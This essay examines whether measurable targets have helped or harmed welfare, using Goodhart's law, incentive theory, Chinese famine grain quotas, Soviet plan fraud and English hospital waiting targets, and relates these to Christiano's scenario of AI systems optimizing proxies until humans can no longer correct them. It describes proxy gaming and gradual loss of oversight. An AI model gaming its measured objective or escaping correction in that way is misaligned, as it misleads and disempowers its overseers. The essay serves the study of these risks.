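# Has governing by measurable targets helped or harmed welfare? The historical record and what it implies for AI

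## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Management by measurable targets means choosing a number, telling an organization what level that number should reach, and attaching rewards or penalties to the result. Governments have set output plans for factories and emission limits for cars. Hospitals have targets for waiting times, schools for test scores, and police forces for crime counts, while sales staff have quotas. In each case, the number is a substitute for the actual goal. A health minister, for example, wants patients to be well and well looked after, but can't measure that directly and so counts how many people waited too long.

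A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but harder to measure. The *underlying goal* is that valued thing, such as health, learning or safety. A proxy becomes a *target* once someone is ordered to bring it to a stated level and faces consequences for failing.

Whether this arrangement leaves people better or worse off is an old question in economics and public administration, and machine learning has made it more important. Developers train AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to improve a score. A school or a sales team has only a few busy people looking for ways to meet its target, while a training run can search far more widely. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how inventively a person, institution or machine searches for ways to raise a proxy. If targets have mostly served people well under the pressure that humans ordinarily apply, that offers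 some limited reassurance about machines.

### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) stated the worry in a form that can be checked against the past. He thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong, and described a slower one. Part I of the essay contrasts several pairs of goals. The first pair is persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many strategies and keep the ones that work, or can model his behaviour and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. These methods don't work for helping Bob decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

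| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Giving that person more knowledge |
| Higher reported life satisfaction | A life that is in fact good |
| Fewer reported crimes | Crimes prevented |
| More wealth on paper | More real control over resources |

People already find the easily measured goals in the left-hand column easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that can be scored quickly, and that it reinforces institutions' existing tendency to favour such goals. People will try to use this power by building proxies for what they care about, but over time the proxies will diverge from the goals. For example, a police force that must reduce complaints and make the public feel safer does so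 at first by policing well, but eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

Christiano grants that people will fight back with some success by recognizing when a proxy has failed, improving it, and forbidding the worst abuses one by one. But he argues that this will stop working as the system grows more complex, because repairing proxies will become too hard for human reasoning. People will then hand that job to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable objective of its own, so the repairs will have the same defect as the proxies they were meant to fix. Later still, any large reform will meet opposition from millions of systems that each pursue some simple goal.

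In Christiano's scenario, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, thoughtful observers disagree about whether the situation is good or bad, and countries that slow down sharply fall behind economically and militarily. The process ends in *lock-in*, when nobody can reverse the situation, even those who see that it is bad. Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the discussion below the essay, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

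A critic objected the same year that history shows no such harm. The critic argued that people try a powerful new method on everything, but soon notice where it gives answers they don't want and stop using it there. In the critic's example, decades of computing have not made anyone give up on love or justice just because no algorithm handles them. This is a claim about the past, so the record of earlier targets is evidence for or against it.

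The historical record is more informative about some steps of Christiano's argument than others. It can show whether proxies diverge from goals under pressure, how often people notice, and how long repairs take. But every past target applied to people whom other people could, with effort, understand, so the record can't show directly what happens once humans can no longer understand what they need to repair.

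### Gaming, effort diversion and hidden loss

Suppose a city tells its police commander to cut reported burglaries by a fifth within the year. The commander may meet the target by preventing burglaries or by some other means.

Officers could log some break-ins as criminal damage, or discourage victims from filing a report. This is *gaming*, which means moving the number in the desired direction without improving the underlying goal, by falsifying records, reclassifying cases or selecting which cases to count. The commander could also move detectives to burglary from fraud, which the target does not cover. The figures would be accurate and burglaries would really fall, but fraud victims would get less help. Moving work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones is *effort diversion*. A *hidden loss* is harm to something valued that the proxy does not record, such as help for fraud victims or the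 trust of residents who found that officers did not want to record their burglaries.

Effort diversion, gaming and hidden loss can occur separately, and treating them as the same thing makes it easy to condemn a target too quickly. Diverting effort can be the whole purpose of a target. For example, if the force had neglected burglary, the city wanted detectives to move to it. Gaming can accompany a real improvement, so that the published figure only exaggerates the gain. A hidden loss can occur without any dishonesty, and it is the hardest of the three to find because an audit of the figures will show nothing wrong.

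### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The most quoted statement about targets began as a joke about monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked its adviser, the economist Charles Goodhart, to find out whether national income and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people in Britain would want to hold. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow definition of money, and for £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since interest rates alone could control the growth of money if the relation held.

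The relation between broad money, incomes and interest rates broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the relation predicted. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform. Banks now competed for large deposits, and they offered such attractive rates that some well-placed borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. The relation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, stayed stable. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the relation almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

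Goodhart used that pattern as the basis for what he calls a jocular footnote at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This claim is known as *Goodhart's law*. In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people who quote the law leave out his further point that an authority that has set a target wants to show that it has met it. The authority can therefore have as much reason as the people it regulates to leave a bad number alone, and may hold back when it sees them manipulating the result.

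Donald Campbell, a founder of the field of programme evaluation, saw a further danger in social policy. The reference entry *Campbell's Law* gives his 1976 statement that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". When a money equation fails, as Goodhart described, forecasters can no longer use it, but Campbell warned that the activity being measured can also get worse. In his example, judging the police by the share of crimes they solve makes policing worse, because officers press offenders to confess, as part of a plea bargain, to crimes they did not commit.

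The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came two decades later. McIntyre (2000) traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. It appears in Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of the growth of auditing in British universities.

The slogan is too strong if taken literally. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, points out that a vaccination programme with a target for smallpox cases can still use the number of cases as a good measure of the disease. It adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. His wording concerned regularities, meaning links between one quantity and another, and a direct count of the thing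 one cares about is not such a link. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because clinics count only the cases that somebody detects and reports, and a nervous official can lower that figure by testing less. A fairer reading is that the slogan applies less as a proxy gets closer to the underlying goal, and as the people being judged lose control over the records.

The slogan also lumps together several ways of failing. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

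- *Regressional.* Whoever selects on a noisy measure selects noise too. The school with the highest score in the country is probably good and probably also lucky. No choice of measure avoids this altogether, so long as the measure is inexact.
- *Extremal.* A relation that holds in the ordinary range may fail outside it, where nobody had data.
- *Causal.* Acting on a relation can change it, as when a builder puts up so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
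- *Adversarial.* Other people have aims of their own. In the standard story, which may not be true, colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents began to breed them.

Only the cobra breeders have a different goal from the authority. The other failures can happen to an honest organization doing its best, so they may still have occurred in a historical case where nobody cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they expect AI to make them matter more.

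### Why strong rewards on one task can starve another

Economists long explained the limits of performance pay by pointing to risk. A bonus that depends on luck burdens workers who dislike uncertainty. But firms use far less incentive pay than this explanation predicts, even where output is easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a different explanation, based on the fact that most jobs involve more than one task.

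In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks. The employer gains a benefit B from all of the worker's effort but observes only noisy measures of some of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α on whatever it can measure. The worker then chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C, according to what suits the worker best. The best contract gives the two of them the largest joint surplus after subtracting the cost of the risk the worker bears.

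Holmstrom and Milgrom's running example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Task 1 is teaching basic skills, which tests measure. Task 2 is teaching curiosity and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate on test scores is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The subscripts mark rates of change. B₁ is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the other kind. The denominator shrinks the bonus only when the teacher dislikes risk (r) and the test is noisy (σ²). The argument depends on the numerator, which is the value of extra measured teaching minus the value of the unmeasured teaching it displaces. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured teaching.

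In an invented example, the teacher is indifferent to risk, so the denominator equals 1, and both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of the other teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is zero, even with a perfectly accurate test. If it displaces a whole unit and the displaced teaching is worth twice as much, the best rate is −1, so the school should penalize high scores. If the two tasks help each other, as when drilling grammar makes essay writing easier to teach, the ratio is negative and the best rate rises above 1.

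An employer who cannot reward a task can thus still encourage it by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. Sometimes it is best to offer no such rewards at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder. Timely completion is measurable, but courtesy, care and good advice are not, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if all three are missing. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how the hours are divided, so he will divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder will put all his effort into speed. The flat fee is therefore better for the homeowner, even if the builder is not averse to risk.

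The result holds only if effort on one task comes entirely at the expense of the other, the unmeasured task is indispensable, and people do some decent work without a bonus. Where these conditions fail, there is again a case for strong rewards. A flat salary is unlikely to achieve much in an organization where staff had been doing very little, a possibility that matters for several of the historical cases.

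Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests putting the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. They also point to business practices that fit the model. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often watch quality closely. Fast-food chains let franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales, but typically give the managers of company-owned branches no explicit incentive. This evidence shows that firms behave as if effort diversion were a real problem, but not how large the problem is. A firm that must survive in a market also has more reason than a ministry to get its bonuses right.

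### What maximizing a proxy does to total value

Effort diversion moves resources, and whether this does harm depends on how they were allocated before. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. People care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and total value is x + y. Resources are finite, so a state of the world is feasible only if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below 0. Each further unit of a good doubles the resources that good uses, so a lopsided world needs more resources than a balanced one with the same total value. Beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximizes x alone. The largest feasible x occurs when y = 0, where 2^x = 19 and x is about 4.25.

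| State (x, y) | Resources used (of 20) | Value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 16 | 6 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 6 |
| (3.32, 3.32), the best attainable | 20 | 6.64 |
| (4.25, 0), where the proxy is highest | 20 | 4.25 |

Whether the target helped or harmed depends on what the outcome is compared with. The target lowered the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point was (3, 3), but raised it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the starting point was (2, 2). In both cases, the result was about 2.4 below the best anyone could have achieved. All three comparisons correctly describe the same outcome, and much of the disagreement about real targets comes from people making different comparisons.

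How successful the programme looks also depends on when it is evaluated. Neth's argument doesn't depend on the route, but suppose the planner leaves beauty alone until resources run out. The programme then moves first from (2, 2) to (4, 2), which is worth 6, a gain of half. After that, more happiness has to come at the expense of beauty, and gaining the last quarter-unit of x means losing two units of y. An evaluator who visited at (4, 2) would report a great success, while one who came at the end would find almost no gain.

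Neth takes the framework from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proves a general result about it. The paper describes the world as a list of features. People want more of every feature, and each one has a lowest possible level and uses up resources. The proxy includes some of the features, rising with each of them, and leaves out the rest. The optimizer raises the proxy as far as resources allow. If this process settles at some state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there.

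To prove this, suppose the proxy were at its maximum while some unmentioned feature was still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum. This happens even if the optimizer does not aim to lower the unmentioned features, as long as it gives them no weight.

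Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since a feature might matter so little that the best world has none of it. But they also show that maximizing the proxy must eventually push total value below any chosen level if a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level, and if some unmentioned feature can fall far enough. In their example, a content feed optimizes for advertising revenue and engagement quality while ignoring diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls.

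Neth finds the first condition, about big changes in any direction, both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example above, yet the planner who starts at (2, 2) still comes out ahead. The second condition fails there, since beauty cannot drop below 0 and the damage stops at that point. The first condition is too strong because it excludes any view of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly do harm in such a world. Neth's own condition for ending up below the starting point is simpler. Some feature the proxy leaves out must be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state that has this feature at its minimum must be worse than the start. Beauty meets this condition at (3, 3), where the start is worth 6 and no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2). Maximizing a proxy therefore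 does net harm when the starting state was already fairly well balanced and something outside the proxy contributed substantially to its value.

Historians can therefore look at how well a service worked before a target was imposed on it. Even a crude target may well do good on balance in a service that was in poor shape, while the same target could ruin one that worked tolerably. The same reasoning also explains why sensible people use proxies. If measuring beauty and steering by true value would use up more than the 2.4 units at stake, the crude proxy is the better choice.

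The mathematics leaves out much of what the cases contain. It concerns the long run and a single optimizer with full control. Real managers lack that control, and a hospital director who wanted to drive kindness to zero would still have nurses who refused. The mathematics also ignores falsified figures and assumes a fixed starting point, although real conditions change even without a target. If a school system was already sliding from (3, 3) towards (2, 2) when the tests arrived, then 4.25 is worse than where it was but better than where it was heading. The *net effect* of a target is the change in welfare, counting both gains and losses, compared with what would have happened without the target. Working out what would have happened is usually harder than counting the gains and losses.

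Finally, the theorem concerns a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered letting a human replace the proxy at regular intervals. They could then guarantee improvement if, among other conditions, the optimizer wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the human can react. Neth doubts that people can usually measure enough to choose the replacements well, and prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse.

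### Four questions for every case

Each historical case has to answer the same four questions.

1. *What did the authority measure, and what hung on it?* A published statistic, a bonus and a threat of arrest are very different amounts of optimization pressure. The distance between the proxy and the underlying goal matters here as well.

2. *What happened to the number?* It usually improved. Where it did not, the target failed on its own terms and the rest of the theory hardly comes into play.

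3. *What happened to the underlying goal, judged by an independent check?* An independent check is data on the goal that the people under judgment neither produce nor answer for, such as a household survey of crime set beside police records, or a test that carries no stakes. Without one, a real gain and a well-gamed figure look the same. The check needs a comparison, too: similar places without the target, or at least the trend before it.

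4. *What did people lose, who noticed, and how long did correction take?* The critic of 2019 expects that those in charge notice soon and stop. Christiano expects repair to work for a while and then to fail. Goodhart's remark about authorities who would rather not know suggests a third possibility, that someone notices early and those with the power to act look away. The cases differ enormously on this last question, with delays that run from months to decades, and the first of them, a system of grain quotas, killed people by the million while the reported harvests rose.

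## Grain quotas in Mao's China and output plans in the Soviet Union

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and factory output faster than any country had before. By then the state controlled almost everything that happened to grain. About four in five people worked on collective farms. They could not legally sell grain, store their own or move away, and most ate in communal kitchens. After each autumn harvest the state took a share to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and fill its reserves. The villages lived on what remained, and had no other source of food if the state took too much.

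### From reported harvest to quota

The proxy was the harvest that local officials reported, and their careers and freedom depended on it. In 1957 the Communist Party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", took away their jobs and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. Criticizing the state's grain policy was one of the main grounds for this. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) found that government officials made up 60 percent of the victims, on average, in 83 counties whose local histories give a breakdown. When Mao asked for a leap in output in 1958, the remaining officials had seen what happened to critics.

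Local officials in China competed to announce record yields, and the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. Each level of government added up the false figures from the level below. The reported national harvest was 88 percent too high in 1958 and 59 percent too high in 1959.

These reports raised the quotas. The state claimed 80 to 90 percent of a farm's surplus, the grain beyond its own needs. Suppose a village grows 100 tons and needs 80. At a rate of 85 percent, it owes 17 tons and keeps 83. If its leaders report 159 tons, the surplus on paper is 79 tons, the quota is 67, and the village keeps 33.

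Officials who had claimed the extra grain could not admit that it did not exist. They accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations. The state never collected as much grain as the inflated figures implied. It still took 40 percent more in 1959 than in 1957, even though the harvest had fallen by 13 percent. Bad weather caused part of that fall, but the Leap itself caused more, by moving farm workers into projects such as rural industry and by weakening the incentive to work.

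### Famine where the land was good

Estimates of famine deaths in China between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. False harvest reports are the familiar explanation, and the central government blamed local leaders for them. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Meng, Qian and Yared calculate that the countryside as a whole kept about 2,330 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, nearly three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent mass death. If so, the famine could have happened only if food was divided very unequally among villages. They also found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, which was not the case in ordinary years.

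"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" blames a procurement rule that was progressive and inflexible. It was progressive because it took a larger share from productive regions, and inflexible because officials set each region's quota before the harvest and did not adjust it afterwards. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so officials based quotas on output from two or more years earlier. The paper illustrates the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food.

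| Tons of grain | Region A (fertile) | Region B (poorer) | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country still has more than the 300 tons it needs, but people in region A starve. Region A's harvest fell by more tons than region B's, and the quota did not account for the fall.

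Official figures from those years are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues estimated each province's harvest from weather records, soil suitability, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count how many people born in each county around the famine were still alive. Counties with better growing conditions had lost more of these children. The researchers estimate that the rule accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths, based on how deaths varied with the gap between expected and actual harvests.

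The claim that average food supplies were ample is less certain than the geographical pattern. It relies on a threshold of 804 calories a day, which is very low. He and Wu treat 165 kilograms of grain a year, or about 1,600 calories a day, as roughly the subsistence level, and in their county data the average amount left to villagers fell below it during the famine. By those figures, hunger would have been widespread even if the grain had been shared equally.

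The state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than two years before, which rigidity also can't fully explain. A quota based on old harvests can be too high after a bad year, especially if planners assume continued growth, but such a large increase suggests that planners' expectations had risen too, and inflated reports are an obvious reason. After the famine, the government kept the rigid system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. China later had harvest declines of 5 to 10 percent per person without another famine. This suggests that the rigid system was deadly because the state was taking nearly everything it thought villages could spare.

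### Ambition and fear

Political pressure is harder to measure. The best-known attempt, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011), compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that excess procurement was about 3 percent higher under alternates and that political rank explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate. These figures are no longer usable, because the *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including misreported statistical models, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method and still found that alternates took more grain, with a gap three times as large among officials ranked close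 to the line between full and alternate membership.

There is clearer evidence that fear drove officials than that ambition did. For 1,389 counties, He and Wu collected the number of purge victims and compared outcomes before and during the Great Leap Forward. An increase from 55 victims to 226 in a county raised the chance of excessive grain collection by 11 percentage points and the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials also exaggerated harvests more often, and by more, where the purge had been harsher.

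A comparison between counties can only detect the effect of *differences* in fear, so the estimate of two deaths per thousand, though small beside the scale of the famine, omits the effect of any fear that all counties shared. Officials in lightly purged counties also read the newspapers and knew what had happened elsewhere. The shares from these studies also don't add up to a complete division of blame, because the causes interacted. False reports raised what the state expected, the rigid rule stopped it from taking less when the harvest failed, and coercion both encouraged the false reports and made officials collect grain that villagers needed to survive.

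Quotas were kept rigid partly to guard against dishonest reporting. Village leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain and hold down future quotas, and newspapers in the late 1950s listed this among "ten evils". A fixed quota gives leaders less reason to lie in either direction, but it also stays the same when they truthfully report a failed harvest.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

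Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959, a few months before the autumn grain collection. Meng and colleagues know of no other leader of his rank who did so. Many of Peng's colleagues did not believe that harvests were down, or blamed any shortage on lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao removed Peng from his post, which showed lower-ranking officials that they could be punished for reporting accurately.

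The leadership had no other source of information to check the reports against. The purge of 1957 had removed many statisticians. Grain markets were banned, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. Hungry people could not move to places with food. A committee of about seven men made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao had cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year.

Deaths peaked in early 1960. The government began to respond systematically that summer, about a year after Peng's warning, by sending workers back to the fields, cutting city rations and letting families grow and cook some of their own food. It ended the famine only in 1961, by sending large amounts of grain to the villages, which used up 30 million tons of reserves. It then played down the number of deaths and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

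### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers faced a milder version of the village leaders' problem. If planners raise the quota whenever a factory beats it, a good year makes the next year's quota harder to meet, so a sensible manager produces less than the factory could. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Martin Weitzman modeled it in *The Ratchet Principle and Performance Incentives* (1980).

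In the model, a manager receives a bonus b for each unit of output above the target. Planners then raise the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit this year therefore earns b at once, but it also raises next year's target by λ, and part of that increase persists in later years. After subtracting the lost future bonuses, discounted at a yearly rate r, the real reward for an extra unit is

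b × r ÷ (r + λ)

If the manager discounts the future by 10 percent a year and planners add 40 percent of any excess to the target, the real reward for extra output is only a fifth of the official one. A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about later targets and holds back less. Planners could remove the incentive to hold back by promising not to adjust targets to past performance (λ = 0), but then they could not use their best information about what the factory can do.

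The ratchet wastes capacity even when nobody falsifies a record. In *Forging Success* (2010), the historian Mark Harrison found an indirect sign of it in the party's files. For 16 cases of false reporting, the paper gives the level of output that the manager claimed. None claimed less than 100 percent of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9 percent, despite generous rewards for exceeding the plan. This is consistent with managers fearing a higher quota, although those who lied may also have wanted to avoid attention.

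### Fraud in the Soviet archives

The most famous stories about Soviet planning are jokes about nails, not evidence about any real factory. In them, a factory judged by the number of nails makes thousands of useless tiny ones, and a factory judged by weight makes a single giant one. Harrison used court and party records, including summaries of 59 trials in 1946 and 1947 and 88 frauds that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962.

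A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. The frauds were correspondingly large, with recorded shortfalls averaging 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations.

A tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its plan for August 1943, although it did not finish the work until mid-September. At the end of September it was 44 percent short of its plan for that month and again reported success. It won third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew the truth, started to grumble. The tanks did eventually arrive. In the same city in late December 1960, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

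Farms often needed a buyer's help to commit fraud. In 1960 officials in Ovruch, a district of Ukraine, gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to deliver in the spring. The state paid the farms 680,000 rubles. When spring came the farms had no potatoes, so they "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their supply plan and the procurement office had bought and sold the potatoes at a profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the workers who were supposed to get the potatoes went hungry.

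The largest scandal began in December 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption by 1965. This required raising deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tons a year. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, promised spectacular results. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and the province counted future deliveries as already made and some meat more than once as it passed between provinces. The scheme collapsed publicly in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

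Harrison argues that the cheating in Ryazan left people better off than honest compliance would have. Larionov would have had to slaughter even more of the herd to meet the target honestly, leaving less meat for later years. The argument seems right for that target, and it helps explain the contrast with China, because the harm from gaming depends on what the authority does with the false number. False meat receipts in Ryazan could spare cattle from slaughter, whereas false harvest reports in China led the state to demand real grain.

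Soviet leaders learned of many frauds and usually did little about them. Four in five of the confirmed party cases ended in reassignment or a lighter penalty, and the punishment was not measurably related to the size of the fraud. Experienced managers were scarce, and local party bosses needed good reports as much as the managers did. Whistle-blowers could expect retaliation from the people they exposed. In 1961 the party's own investigators admitted that they had received warnings about fraud in agriculture and had not told the Central Committee. Goodhart noted this reluctance in authorities that want to show they have met a target. People who lived with the results, such as the furious residents of the unfinished flats, often exposed the fraud.

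These records can't show how common fraud was, because they contain only cases that someone detected and chose to pursue. They also don't show whether Soviet citizens would have been better off without output plans, since that depends on what would have replaced the plans.

### Checking official growth from space

If every manager exaggerated output by the same proportion each year, the economy's reported size would be too large but its reported growth rate would be right. The economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956 that Soviet cheating worked roughly like this. Harrison found that fraud came in waves, so figures for particular years may be unreliable, but he thinks managers' fraud is unlikely to have distorted long-run growth figures much.

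Governments can also falsify figures at the top, and satellite data offer a way to test for this. Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official national income with each country's brightness at night, which usually increases as its economy grows. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported income in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, true growth of 4 percent would be reported as 5.4 percent, and after twenty years the reported economy would be about 30 percent too large.

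The test depends on light and income being related in the same way in autocracies and democracies. They might not be if, for example, autocracies grow through industries that produce little light. The gap remained after Martinez accounted for differences in economic structure, urbanization and access to electricity. It was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which manipulation explains better than industry does. Some unmeasured difference could still account for part of the gap, and the older satellites recorded bright city centres poorly, so the estimate is better evidence about autocracies as a group than about any one country. Its main strength is that the satellite readings are an independent check. China's government later sought a check of this kind for itself when it installed automated pollution monitors.

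## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government gave its hospitals targets so strict that the policy scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared the system to Soviet planning and called it "targets and terror". Taxes fund the National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, so people wait for planned operations instead of paying for them. The waits were so unpopular that Tony Blair had made shortening them one of his five pledges in the 1997 election.

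The proxy was the number of patients who had waited longer than a set maximum for admission to hospital. The government set the maximum at 18 months for March 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months in December 2005. It also published an annual rating of zero to three stars for every hospital trust (an organization that runs one or more hospitals). Six of the nine targets that mattered most for the rating concerned waiting. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that 12 trusts received no stars in 2001 and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

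### England compared with Scotland and Wales

Until 1999 the government in London set health policy for the whole United Kingdom. Scotland and Wales then gained governments of their own, which also spent much more on health but did not punish managers for long waits. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used this difference in policy to estimate the effect of the English targets in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits between the late 1990s and 2000 to 2004 from the change in English waits over the same period.

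On this measure, the targets cut the mean wait by 13 days. They cut the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. Planned admissions also rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland.

The estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the 13 days came from waits lengthening in Scotland rather than shortening in England. Most of the effect credited to the targets therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. This is plausible, because the two countries had similar trends before 2000 and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later followed the Scottish pattern.

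Propper and colleagues checked whether other care had suffered by comparing death rates in England and Scotland. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points in England relative to Scotland (the average was 1.7 percent). For heart attacks, it fell by 2.1 points (the average was 15.8 percent). The targets probably did not cause these falls, because heart-attack patients don't join a waiting list, and English hospitals under greater pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates than the rest. But the figures are good evidence that the targets did not greatly harm the patients whom hospitals treated.

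The gaming that Propper and colleagues did find involved the waiting list itself. A hospital could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or could not attend on the date offered, which stopped the count of their waiting time. It could also remove patients from the list altogether. The researchers measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of patients on its list who would exceed the waiting limit within three months unless treated. A hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients per quarter than one at the 10th, but it also removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more.

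Some of these removals were surely proper, because waiting lists include people who have died or gone elsewhere for treatment. The death rates can't show how many were improper, because they cover only patients who were admitted to hospital. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that some people removed from the lists may never have received hospital treatment.

Wales is a sharper comparison because it also had waiting-time targets and similar growth in funding, but missing a Welsh target carried no penalty, and managers believed that failure would bring extra money. Besley and colleagues compared the numbers of patients waiting in the two countries at the end of each quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. They estimate that in a typical English hospital the 18-, 15- and 12-month limits each cut the number of patients waiting beyond the limit to zero, and that the nine-month limit cut it by two-thirds.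 The English targets worked because managers were penalised for missing them.

Besley and colleagues also found that, after the first two limits took effect, more English patients were waiting between three and nine months. Hospitals had apparently treated the longest-waiting patients sooner by leaving newer ones in the queue. Without this reordering, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years of star ratings. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Propper and colleagues, who studied patients after admission instead of those still in the queue, found no clear evidence that urgent cases waited longer.

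The measured side effects may have been so small for several reasons. Doctors and the public already agreed that the waits were too long, and hospitals had years of notice and plenty of new money. In terms of Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the NHS started some way below the best it could do, and its resources were growing, so shorter waits did not have to come at the expense of other care. Besley and colleagues add that star ratings also took account of death rates, readmissions, inspections, and surveys of patients and staff. A manager who neglected everything else to shorten waits risked a bad score on those other measures.

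### The four-hour rule
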